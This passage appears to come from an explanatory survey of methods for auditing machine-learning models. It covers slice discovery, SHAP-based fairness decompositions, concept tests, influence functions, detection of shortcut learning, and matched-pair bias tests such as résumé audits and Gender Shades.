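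On a model that classified faces by gender, five spotlights picked out faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The search had no access to labels for age or race. On a model that judged whether Amazon reviews were positive, one spotlight found reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because its training sentences were all in English. Reading the reviews with the highest losses would have missed this, since the star rating contradicted the text in nearly all of them. The results were more ambiguous for chest X-rays and for a question-answering task.

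The spotlight leaves people to work out what the inputs have in common. Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Domino: Discovering Systematic Errors with Cross-Modal Embeddings*, adds a description. It has three steps:

1. **Embed.** A separate model, trained on images paired with text, places both in a single space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog".
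2. **Slice.** A clustering algorithm groups images that lie close together and also have similar true labels and similar predictions. This keeps the model's mistakes apart from similar images that it got right.
3. **Describe.** The algorithm looks for text that lies close to what distinguishes the slice from the rest of its class.

For example, if most photographs of birds in the training data also show sky, a bird detector may report birds in empty skies. Domino could group those mistakes and describe them as pictures of sky.

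All of these searches need examples of the failure in the data. For slices too rare to find this way, Metzen and colleagues generate the images. An auditor lists dimensions such as colour, weather and background, and a text-to-image model produces pictures of each combination. To limit the number of combinations, the procedure can use a subset that still covers, for example, every pairing of a colour with a background. The researchers found particular kinds of minivan picture that classifiers often mistook for snowploughs, pickups or police vans. The generator sometimes draws the wrong thing, so they rank combinations by the median result, which a few bad pictures barely affect.

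### How well the searches work

Researchers usually test a search method by planting a slice, or group with high error, and checking whether the method finds it. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted slices by making a type of image rare in the training data, linking the label to an irrelevant feature, or corrupting some of the labels. Their method, Domino, found 36% of the planted slices, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the exact name of the slice in 35% of the tests.

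The usual score is Precision@10. For each slice the search returns, the evaluator takes the ten inputs that belong to it most strongly and calculates the fraction that come from the planted slice. The highest fraction is the score. If there are several planted slices, the evaluator averages their scores.

Finding a planted slice is easier than finding an unknown one, and this score makes it easier still. A search that returns 20 slices gets 0.9 if one of them has nine of its top ten images in the planted slice, even if the other 19 are meaningless. An auditor, unlike the evaluator, wouldn't know which of the 20 to look at. The planted slice also has a simple name because researchers build it from already labelled attributes, but real failures may not follow those labels. The score can also be unfair to a search, because a trained model may have weaknesses besides the planted one, and finding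 one of those counts as a miss. For this reason, Eyuboglu and colleagues also ran tests with simulated predictions, in which errors outside the planted slice were random.

Domino's descriptions come from a separate model and may not match what the audited model relied on. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to tie the description more closely to the audited model. CB-SLICE works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can understand, such as "blond hair", and then predict the label from those concepts alone. It sets each concept to present or absent and measures how the prediction changes, to find the concepts that most affect the model's wrong answers. It then groups the wrong answers by their predicted concepts and describes each slice by the concepts that most determine which inputs fall into it. The researchers compared Precision@10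 on four image datasets with planted or well-known slices. These are the scores for one type of concept bottleneck model.

| Dataset | Spotlight | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Sums of two handwritten digits | 0.05 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

The bird dataset is a standard test designed so that the background misleads the model, but the model still classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly. CB-SLICE traced the errors in one slice, land birds mistaken for waterbirds, to the concept "medium size", which the model had wrongly predicted. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, so size as well as background misled the model. Another slice, which nobody had planted, contained pairs of digits in which the model read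 a 3 on the right as a 2. Konforti and colleagues had no right answer to score such slices against, so they could assess them only by inspection. Their method also needs a concept bottleneck model and a good list of concepts, so it doesn't work directly on most existing models.

Another approach is to write the descriptions first. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for object detection, where errors often involve relations between things, such as a person standing in front of a bicycle. A language model proposes hypotheses from general knowledge and image captions. A second model rates how well each object fits each hypothesis, from 0 to 1. The method keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more common as the rating rises. It kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" and rejected "very distant cars", for which the trend was inconsistent.

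Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching real detection and segmentation errors to descriptions written by experts. On the detection part of this benchmark, GH-ESD had a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best rival, which searches combinations of tags. GH-ESD also produced far fewer false leads. A language model judged 74% of its 102 hypotheses relevant to a known slice, compared with 36% of the rival's 3,666 combinations. But a method like GH-ESD can only test hypotheses that a language model proposes, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the list may be incomplete.

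Precision@10 scores from different studies are not comparable. Domino scores 1.00 on the bird dataset in the GH-ESD experiments but between 0.53 and 0.72 in the CB-SLICE experiments. Konforti and colleagues drew their validation images from the training set, where birds mostly appear against their usual backgrounds, and this may have made the slices harder to find.

### Slices in language models

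Groups with high error are harder to find for language models because generated text is often neither right nor wrong. *BehaviorBox* (2025) avoids this problem by looking for the kinds of text on which one language model does better than another. Other researchers use only tasks with clear answers.

Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) let a person guide the search in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. A classifier learns to recognise members of a slice from the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight language model, and a person labels the examples it is least certain about. On a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the best version was 85.8% accurate at recognising one slice, comments to which readers had reacted with "disagree", using 250 of the 12,504 available labels. Slices about identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, were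 easier to learn than slices based on readers' reactions, probably because the comments in them share vocabulary. The researchers had defined all of these slices in advance, so the experiment measures how few labels a person needs to map out a slice after noticing it. The 85.8% is also hard to interpret without a baseline, since a rule that put no comments in the slice would be right about every comment outside it.

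*EvalTree*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), organises the questions in a benchmark by the ability they require. A language model writes a short description of the ability that each question tests. An algorithm groups questions with similar descriptions into clusters, then keeps dividing the clusters until it reaches single questions. The language model then names each cluster by summarising the clusters inside it. This produces a tree with broad abilities near the top and specific ones further down. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, was 75.1% accurate at counting combinations and arrangements but only 49.1% accurate at geometry problems that use trigonometry.

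To list a model's weaknesses, EvalTree works down from the top of its tree of clusters and tests whether accuracy in each cluster is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a cluster only if all the large enough clusters directly inside it are also below the threshold. Otherwise it examines the smaller clusters, so that it won't report "algebra" when the model is weak only in abstract algebra. When Zeng and colleagues planted ten weaknesses in simulated results, EvalTree usually recovered them better than two earlier methods. Training data written to address the weaknesses it found in a real model raised accuracy in mathematics 2.5 times as much as data written for mathematics in general.

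EvalTree also found an apparent weakness in GPT-4 that came from how people voted. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a cluster of requests about ethical and sensitive communication. Many of these requests were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused. EvalTree located the low scores correctly, but its description of the cluster suggested the wrong reason for them.

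EvalTree runs many tests and does not correct for their number, so some clusters may look weak by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) addresses this problem with a procedure called JANUS. It starts with a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and measures how much error rates differ between questions with and without each property. It then randomly shuffles the yes and no labels to create decoys, which show how large a difference can arise by chance. A property that beats the decoys must also show a difference of at least ten points, in the same direction, on questions not used in the search.

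In an experiment with 160 questions about linked tables, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 65% wrong when the answer took three lookups and 7.5% wrong when it took one, a pattern that JANUS confirmed. On samples from two public benchmarks, the existing search tool SliceLine found groups with high error rates, but JANUS confirmed none of the properties that Repantis and colleagues chose to test. Standard statistical tests also confirmed none of them, and one of these tests raised fewer false alarms than JANUS in simulations with no real patterns.

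The lack of confirmed patterns is weak evidence that there were none. In simulations with samples of the same size, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 10 points less than 4% of the time. For JANUS to confirm a difference 80% of the time, it had to be about 36 points on one benchmark and 46 on the other. Reporting every high-error group would include flukes, but a strict check on 115 or 150 questions will miss most moderate biases.

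### From a slice to a hypothesis

A description can fit a slice well without being related to the errors. If a model fails on a set of street scenes at night, "a photo of a street" fits every image in the set, but it also fits the daytime scenes that the model handles well. *What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares each cluster of hard images with the most similar cluster of easy ones, and prefers sentences that fit the hard cluster better than the easy one. It also separately measures how many images in the cluster a sentence fits and whether the model does worse on images that the sentence fits.

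In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether people draw correct conclusions from slices. They used a model that detects objects in photographs and focused on five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 slices of images in which the model often missed the object. For comparison, the researchers made 20 more sets by picking at random from the images where the model missed the object. Fifteen computing students with experience in machine learning each looked at 12 of the 60 sets, without knowing how the sets were made. For each set, they saw the top 20 images, wrote down where they thought the model did badly, and marked the images that matched their description. Three students saw each set, which gave 180 hypotheses.

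The researchers then searched for photographs that matched each hypothesis and measured the model's accuracy on them. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than its accuracy on that kind of object in general.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images that matched the description, out of 20 |
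|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Both algorithms produced sets that people found easier to describe, but ease of description did not indicate whether a hypothesis was correct. Across the two algorithms, 61% of all hypotheses were correct, compared with 60% of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images.

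This happens because the algorithms select for errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of trains whatever the weather. In 100 photographs of trains in snow, it will miss 30. An algorithm that looks for similar images with high error could return 20 of those 30 and leave out the 70 that the model detected. "Trains in snow" would then describe every image in the slice, although snow makes no difference to the model. To check whether snow matters, researchers can test the model on other photographs of trains in snow, including ones it gets right.

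People also disagreed about what they saw. All three wrote equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the slices from the two algorithms, and they wrote three different ones for 30%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this disagreement could be useful if a team discussed and tested the rival hypotheses. But one person's description of a slice reflects that person's guess as well as the model's behaviour.

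Testing a hypothesis on new examples can show where a model makes more errors, but not why. For example, all three people agreed on the slice "broccoli on pizza". Even if the model does miss broccoli there, the pieces may be too small, cheese may hide them, or the model may have learned to expect broccoli beside other vegetables. Each of these causes calls for different training photographs.

A successful repair doesn't always show why a model failed either. After GH-ESD found that a detector performed poorly on bicycles partly hidden by a person, Zhang and colleagues retrained the detector with extra weight on such images. Its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle photographs. These images were clearly a good target for retraining, but the detector could have failed on them because too little of the bicycle was visible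 or because it confused the outlines of the bicycle and the rider.

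## What attributions, concept tests and training examples reveal

An auditor may know that a detector misses partly hidden bicycles without knowing what in the pictures it responds to. Attributions score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Concept activation tests measure how sensitive a model is to a concept a person can name, such as stripes, and rankings of training examples show which data most affected a prediction. All of these methods can help confirm a suspected bias, but they are much less dependable for finding one that nobody has thought of.

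### How SHAP splits a gap in average scores

Shapley values, which Pastor and colleagues used to divide a group's excess errors among its attributes, can also divide a model's output among the features of its input. SHAP, a popular attribution method, uses the same formula, with divergence(J) replaced by the model's expected output when only the features in J are known. For a loan applicant, a feature's attribution is therefore the average change in expected output when that feature is revealed. Before any feature is revealed, the expected output is the baseline, which is the model's average output over all applicants. Since the changes lead from the baseline to the actual output, they must add up:

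output for a person = baseline + sum of that person's attributions

An auditor can average this equation over each of two groups and subtract one from the other. The baseline is the same for everyone, so it cancels:

gap in average score = sum over features of (average attribution in group A − average attribution in group B)

Suppose a lender's model gives risk scores between 0 and 1, and the average is 0.70 in group A and 0.30 in group B. The groups are the same size, so the baseline is 0.50.

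| Feature | Average attribution, A | Average attribution, B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | +0.125 | −0.125 | 0.25 |
| Income | +0.050 | −0.050 | 0.10 |
| Late payments | +0.025 | −0.025 | 0.05 |
| Total | +0.200 | −0.200 | 0.40 |

Credit history accounts for 0.25 of the 0.40 gap. Retraining the model without it wouldn't necessarily reduce the gap to 0.15, because the new model might get much of the same information from other features. A feature's total also doesn't show where in the feature's range the gap arises. *FALE* (Giannopoulos, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2023) therefore plots how a gap changes with the value of a feature. In the paper's example, a model that predicted who had a high income favoured men over women by 17.7 percentage points overall, and by more among middle-aged people.

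This method explains scores, and two groups can have the same average score even when the model's errors differ between them. Suppose half the people in each group default. In group A, the model gives 0.9 to everyone who will default and 0.1 to everyone who won't. In group B, it gives everyone 0.5. The average score is 0.5 in both groups, so there is no gap to explain, even though the scores separate defaulters from everyone else in A but not in B.

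To explain the errors, the auditor has to attribute the loss instead of the score. If the loss is the squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment), it averages 0.01 in A and 0.25 in B. Each person's starting point is the average loss from giving them other people's scores, and a feature's attribution is how much revealing it raises or lowers that loss. The differences in attributions between the groups add up to the 0.24 gap here, but only because the groups have the same default rate and therefore the same average starting point. If the rates differed, part of the gap could come from the starting points and not be attributed to any feature. The calculation also requires true outcomes, so wrong labels will distort it.

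### What a feature's share can mean

SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* uses a simulation to show what the split can and can't reveal. The simulation creates 10,000 loan applicants whose true risk of default is unrelated to their sex, then corrupts their records in various ways.

In one scenario, the records understate women's incomes by up to $30,000. The model then gives women higher risk scores, and the split correctly traces the gap to reported income. But the split would look the same if women really did earn less. The error in the records is detectable only because the data is simulated and the true incomes are known.

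Another scenario leaves a quarter of women's defaults out of the training labels. At first this has no effect on the gap, because none of the model's features is correlated with sex, so the model can't learn the difference. Once the model receives a score for purchases from "brand X", which is correlated with sex, women get lower risk scores than men. The split assigns this gap to the brand X score, although the fault is in the labels.

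The split is most useful when two biases offset each other. If the records omit some of women's defaults and also understate their job histories, the overall gap disappears, but the split shows that the brand X score lowers women's risk scores and job history raises them. A woman who never shops at brand X is still penalised for the errors in her job history, with nothing to offset them.

Adding sex as an input helps to separate the two faults. In the SHAP simulation, the brand X score's entire share moved to sex, while job history's share did not change. This correctly showed that the brand X fault was an error in the labels and the job history fault was an error in a feature. Real data are harder to interpret, because sex could also capture a true difference in risk that no other feature records.

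Correlated features cause a further problem, because some versions of SHAP can attribute part of a model's output to a feature it doesn't use. If a model uses income but not postcode, for example, learning someone's postcode can still change the model's expected output, because postcodes help to predict income. Other versions avoid this by treating the features as independent, but they test the model on combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a huge loan with tiny monthly repayments.

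In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino of the Bank of England measured how correlation between features affects SHAP and three other methods. They generated data in which they knew how much each of 50 features mattered, and compared the true ranking with each method's ranking. With independent features, the rank correlation between the two was close to 1. With mildly correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in many runs the methods ranked one of the three most important features far too low. Some of the disagreement may come from the models, because the true ranking is based on the process that generated the data. If a model learned to rely on the wrong features, a correct explanation would differ from the true ranking. Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related features, such as everything about credit behaviour, and reporting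 one attribution for each group.

### Concept tests and influential training examples

On an image, an attribution is a map of important pixels, and a person still has to decide what the pixels represent. A concept activation test starts with the concept. The best-known version, TCAV, works like this:

1. The user collects images that contain the concept, such as X-rays with a hospital's tag in the corner, and others that don't.
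2. The network processes all of them, and a simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets using the activations in one layer. The classifier's weights define a direction in the activations that corresponds to the tag.
3. For images of a given class, the user calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for the class.

The sensitivity in the last step is the gradient of the class score (how fast it changes as the activations change) multiplied by the concept's direction. The TCAV score is the share of images for which this sensitivity is positive. For example, an auditor could use it to check whether a model's score for skin cancer depends on skin tone. The test covers only concepts for which someone has collected images.

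Rankings of training examples address where a prediction came from. The direct way to measure an example's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see how the loss on a test image changes. That is too slow to repeat for thousands of examples, so influence functions estimate the result:

influence of training example i on test example t = −∇ℓ(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on an example with respect to the model's parameters, and H describes how sharply the total training loss curves as the parameters change. A negative value means that giving example i more weight would lower the loss on t. If a model diagnoses arthritis in a tagged X-ray and the most influential training images all have the same tag, the user has reason to suspect that the model is using the tag as a shortcut.

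### Testing explanations on unknown shortcuts

Ordinary tests often miss shortcuts because the test data tend to contain the same shortcuts as the training data, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues investigated whether explanations are better at revealing them. They trained models to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. For some models, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

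To check that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the signal to images the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as a shortcut model if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the class associated with the signal. To count as normal, a model had to switch less than 10% of the time for every signal. They then used three measures of reliability.

- **Known signal:** How closely does a shortcut model's explanation of an image with the signal match an ideal explanation that highlights only the signal? High is good.
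- **Cause for concern:** How similar are the explanations from shortcut and normal models on images without the signal? High is bad, because a user who looks only at such images would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** How similar are the explanations from the two models on images with the signal? High is bad, because the normal model would appear to use the shortcut too.

For attribution maps, the researchers measured visual similarity on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. They tested four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each pixel. These are the results for bone age.

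| Signal and measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur: known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

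The maps highlighted the tag fairly well but largely missed the blur. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag but also most prone to false alarms. On tagged images, the similarity between normal models' maps and an ideal map of the tag was 0.46 to 0.61 for bone age and 0.73 to 0.81 for dog breeds. A map that highlights a tag is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second measure that the maps would not alert a user who didn't know about the tag, but the figures are less clear. Three of the methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale, so their maps for the two models did differ on ordinary images. The measure can't show whether a person would recognise the difference as a sign of trouble.

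Concept tests detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only concepts that radiologists use, such as particular bones, they found no significant difference between shortcut and normal models. Concept tests raised fewer false alarms than attribution maps. A variant that finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and failed on the stripe and the blur.

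Rankings of training examples could reveal that a model relied on a shortcut if the user started with a test image that contained the shortcut signal. For such an image, more of the top-ranked training images also contained the signal when the model relied on it than when it didn't. But a common check on these rankings is whether the top examples belong to the same class as the test image. Shortcut models did better on this check than normal models, so it could make a faulty model look sound.

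The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed model, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About a quarter were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter had no familiarity with the field. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts but did not warn the others (the "blind" participants). In a control condition, participants saw only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

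| Explanation | Normal model, blind | Normal model, warned | Shortcut model, blind | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who were warned and saw concept tests rejected the shortcut model. Participants who weren't warned rated it 3 instead of 4 when they saw explanations, and the researchers marked these results as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and training examples lowered the rating of the normal model by just as much.

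### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticised these measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, then reached a more favourable result. They made artificial attribution maps, some ideal and some pure noise, for a model that sorted simple shapes. In this setting, the three measures barely distinguished the ideal maps, which scored 1.00, 0.99 and 0.99, from the noise, which scored 0.97, 1.00 and 1.00.

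Their alternative replaces the human user with a classifier. For each type of shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier on explanations of 140 of these models to predict which ones relied on the shortcut, and tested it on the remaining 60. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. They used two sets of simple images and three shortcuts: a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image.

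| Explanation | Flat shapes | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

For the 3D shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even with maps of images that neither contained the shortcut nor belonged to the class associated with it. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that revealed the shortcut. So explanations can contain a lot of information about a shortcut that people don't notice. This information is hard to use, because the classifier learned from many models that the researchers had already labelled, all with the same shortcut, whereas an auditor usually has one model and doesn't know what shortcut to look for.

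### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

An explanation can also mislead an auditor about a difference between groups if its fidelity is lower for one of them. Many explanations use a simple model to imitate a complicated one. LIME, for instance, fits a simple linear model to the behaviour of the original model around a single input. The simple model's output equals the original's plus some error, so averaging over two groups gives:

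gap in the explanation = gap in the model + (average error in A − average error in B)

Suppose a model approves 40% of group A and 30% of group B, but an explanation of the model puts these rates at 36% and 34%. The gap then appears to be 2 points instead of 10. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove the relationship between such errors and the apparent gap, and measure the errors on four datasets covering income, law students, intensive-care patients and reoffending.

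Fidelity here is the share of people for whom the explanation gives the same classification as the model. When LIME explained a neural network's predictions about which law students would pass the bar exam, its fidelity for one racial group was 21.4 percentage points below the average. On the income data, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, and the sex with lower fidelity was 6.9 points below the average. These figures imply that this sex made up about two thirds of the data, so the smaller group doesn't always get the worse explanations.

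SHAP had no fidelity gaps when it used all the features, because its attributions add up exactly to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited the explanation to fewer features, as people often do to make it readable. Simple models that imitate the original model across the whole dataset also had gaps, with one group up to 13.5 points below the average. Putting extra weight on the examples that LIME's simple models got wrong reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets when the original model was a neural network. Balancing the groups in the data used to train the dataset-wide explanations mostly didn't help.

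### Groups for which a feature matters unusually

Attributions can also guide a search for groups, much like the searches for high error described earlier. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, look for a feature and a group such that the feature matters much more, or much less, in that group than overall:

disparity = |average importance in the group − average importance in the whole dataset|

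The algorithm searches groups defined by weighted combinations of protected attributes, within a chosen range of sizes, and the disparities it finds are checked on data not used in the search. For example, a model might treat studying finance as a sign of a bright student, which would fail in a minority group whose bright students are steered towards mathematics.

In the COMPAS data, the search found a group, largely Native American and Black men, for whom the number of prior offences mattered much more than usual to a model's predictions of reoffending. The group made up about 9% of the training data. The model's accuracy was only about one point lower for this group and its false positive rate about one point higher, so a search for high error might have missed it. Training a separate model for the group raised accuracy by 7% and cut the false positive rate by 7.5%.

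Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a disparity of this kind does not prove bias, because the feature may simply be correlated with the attributes that define the group. In a linear model, the SHAP attribution for prior offences is a fixed weight multiplied by the difference between a person's number of offences and the average number. A group with many prior offences will therefore have large attributions even though the model gives each offence the same weight in every group. Error rates for the groups that the search found often differed from those for the population, but the difference sometimes favoured the group.

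### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a bias

Explanations are most dependable when an auditor suspects a particular feature, can see or name it, and has inputs that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions for those inputs and for the output that the feature is thought to favour. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on hospital tags should therefore compute attributions on tagged X-rays for the score of the class associated with the tag. Attribution maps can highlight a tag that has no effect on the prediction, so she should then remove the tag and check whether the prediction changes.

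The hate-speech experiments in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* meet these conditions, because the researchers knew which words referred to race, gender or religion. They took 4,000 predictions about comments that mentioned race and flagged the half in which a gradient-based method gave the words about race the largest attributions. Changing the race in a comment shifted the model's probability by an average of 5.0 points in the flagged half and 0.1 in the other half. Asking a language model to spot the biased predictions worked less well. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, flagged 399 predictions, and the average shift was 4.4 points among those and 2.4 among the rest.

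The same attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Changing the words in a small sample and measuring the effect was a better guide and often took less computation. The researchers suggest that training a model to be less biased may also change its attributions, which would make them hard to compare across models.

A correct attribution doesn't show that a feature is a shortcut. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks that detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Attributions correctly showed that the networks relied on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image, but presented these markers in the same way as cloudy areas of the lung. Recognising the markers as a shortcut required knowing where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

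Discovery is more promising when researchers combine many explanations and put the results into words. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, tested this on models that recognise sounds. They trained five models, each on clips that paired two sounds: applause with laughter, birds with wind, cars with male speech, liquids with female speech, and dogs with clocks. Four of the five learned the shortcut of relying on the second sound. The model for liquids, for example, had a recall of 0.85 on clips with speech and 0.58 without it. The exception was the dog model, which did equally well with and without clocks.

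To find the shortcuts, the researchers silenced everything in each clip except the moments with the highest attributions. Six audio models described what remained, and a language model listed sounds that recurred across 30 clips of one class but not in other classes. A sound stayed on the list if at least three of the audio models supported it. The lists included laughter, male speech and speaking, which exposed three of the four shortcuts without anyone naming them in advance. For birds, the list contained only "continuous sound", so someone would have to listen to the clips to identify the wind.

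Bolaños and colleagues also point out that the unwanted sounds were missing from the lists for models trained on clean clips. That is weak evidence, because those clips didn't contain the sounds. The dog model is a better control, because its clips did contain clocks, which it had not learned to rely on, and no clock appeared on its list. But this is only one case, and the lists contained mistakes, such as "explosion" for applause and "sneezing" for a dog.

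Candidate biases still need confirmation. In a standard dataset of sentence pairs, for example, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction", but a classifier trained on the data may not use the word. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose such patterns, then tests each one by editing it out of the text and measuring how the classifier's output changes.

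## Changing one attribute at a time and comparing the model's stated reasons

Removing a word from a text to see whether a classifier's output changes is a small matched-pair test. The hard part of such tests is making two versions of an input that differ only in the attribute being tested, such as an applicant's sex.

### Résumé experiments on employers

The method is older than machine learning. By 1970, researchers in Britain were sending employers applications from fictitious candidates of different ethnic backgrounds. In the best-known study of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They gave half of the résumés names that people associate with White Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half names associated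 with Black Americans, such as Jamal Jones. They chose the names from birth certificates and dropped any, such as Jerome, that people in a street survey often did not link to the expected race.

Applicants with White names received one callback for about every 10 résumés, and applicants with Black names received one for about every 15. A White name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years of experience. Better résumés brought 30% more callbacks for applicants with White names and a much smaller increase for those with Black names.

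Earlier studies had sent pairs of actors to interviews, but two actors always differ in more than race, and they knew what the study was for. Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided both problems by using paper applications and assigning the names at random, so that the two sets of résumés were alike on average in everything else. They could not send an employer the same résumé under two names, because the employer would notice. An auditor can do exactly that with a model, which makes small effects easier to detect. (Whether changing a name amounts to changing a person's race is a separate question.)

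### Skin tone or hair length?

Changing one attribute of a photograph is much harder than changing a name, so most studies of face analysis have compared photographs of different people. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so the researchers built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each person on a six-point scale of skin types, with the first three types counted as lighter and the other three as darker. The systems did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

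These figures show which people the errors affected, but they don't show that skin tone caused the errors. About 97% of the darker-skinned people in the collection were members of African parliaments, so skin tone was correlated with any other differences between the countries' portraits. For example, *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost none of the lighter-skinned women had short hair.

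Hair length could therefore produce a gap between skin tones even if the classifiers responded only to hair, just as thin credit files produced the gap between East and West in the earlier lending example.

To separate the two, Balakrishnan and colleagues used an image generator that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. Their procedure had four steps:

1. They generated 5,000 random faces and paid people to rate each one for gender, skin tone, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup and smiling.
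2. For each attribute, they fitted a linear model that predicted the rating from the face's numbers. The model's weights define a direction, and moving a face's numbers in that direction changes the attribute.
3. They corrected the directions so that changing one attribute would disturb the others less.
4. From each of 1,000 starting points, they generated eight faces, covering every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance.

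The correction in the third step is simple when there are only two attributes. If **h** is the direction for hair length and **g** is the direction for gender, both of length 1, then

corrected hair direction = **h** − (**h** · **g**) **g**

The product **h** · **g** measures how much the two directions overlap. Subtracting the overlap leaves a direction that changes predicted hair length but not predicted gender. Without this correction, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.

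Five people then rated each attribute of each of the 8,000 faces. Synthetic faces have no true gender, so the researchers counted a classifier as wrong when it disagreed with these ratings. They removed faces that looked fake or ambiguous, along with those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335.

They tested two classifiers of their own, trained on different public collections of faces. On a copy of the parliamentary portraits, both did worst on darker-skinned women, just as the commercial systems had. On the synthetic faces, they made more errors on short-haired women than on long-haired women, but skin tone had no consistent effect. The researchers checked this with a regression on 17 yes-or-no features:

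log odds of an error = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₇x₁₇

Each x is 1 if the face has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each β is the change in the log odds of an error when that feature is present and the others stay the same. Gender, hair length, age, facial hair and makeup had significant effects, while skin tone had a negligible effect.

The two studies suggest different fixes. Engineers who saw only the portrait results would probably add images of darker-skinned women to the training data, but the synthetic-face results suggest adding images of short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin tone.

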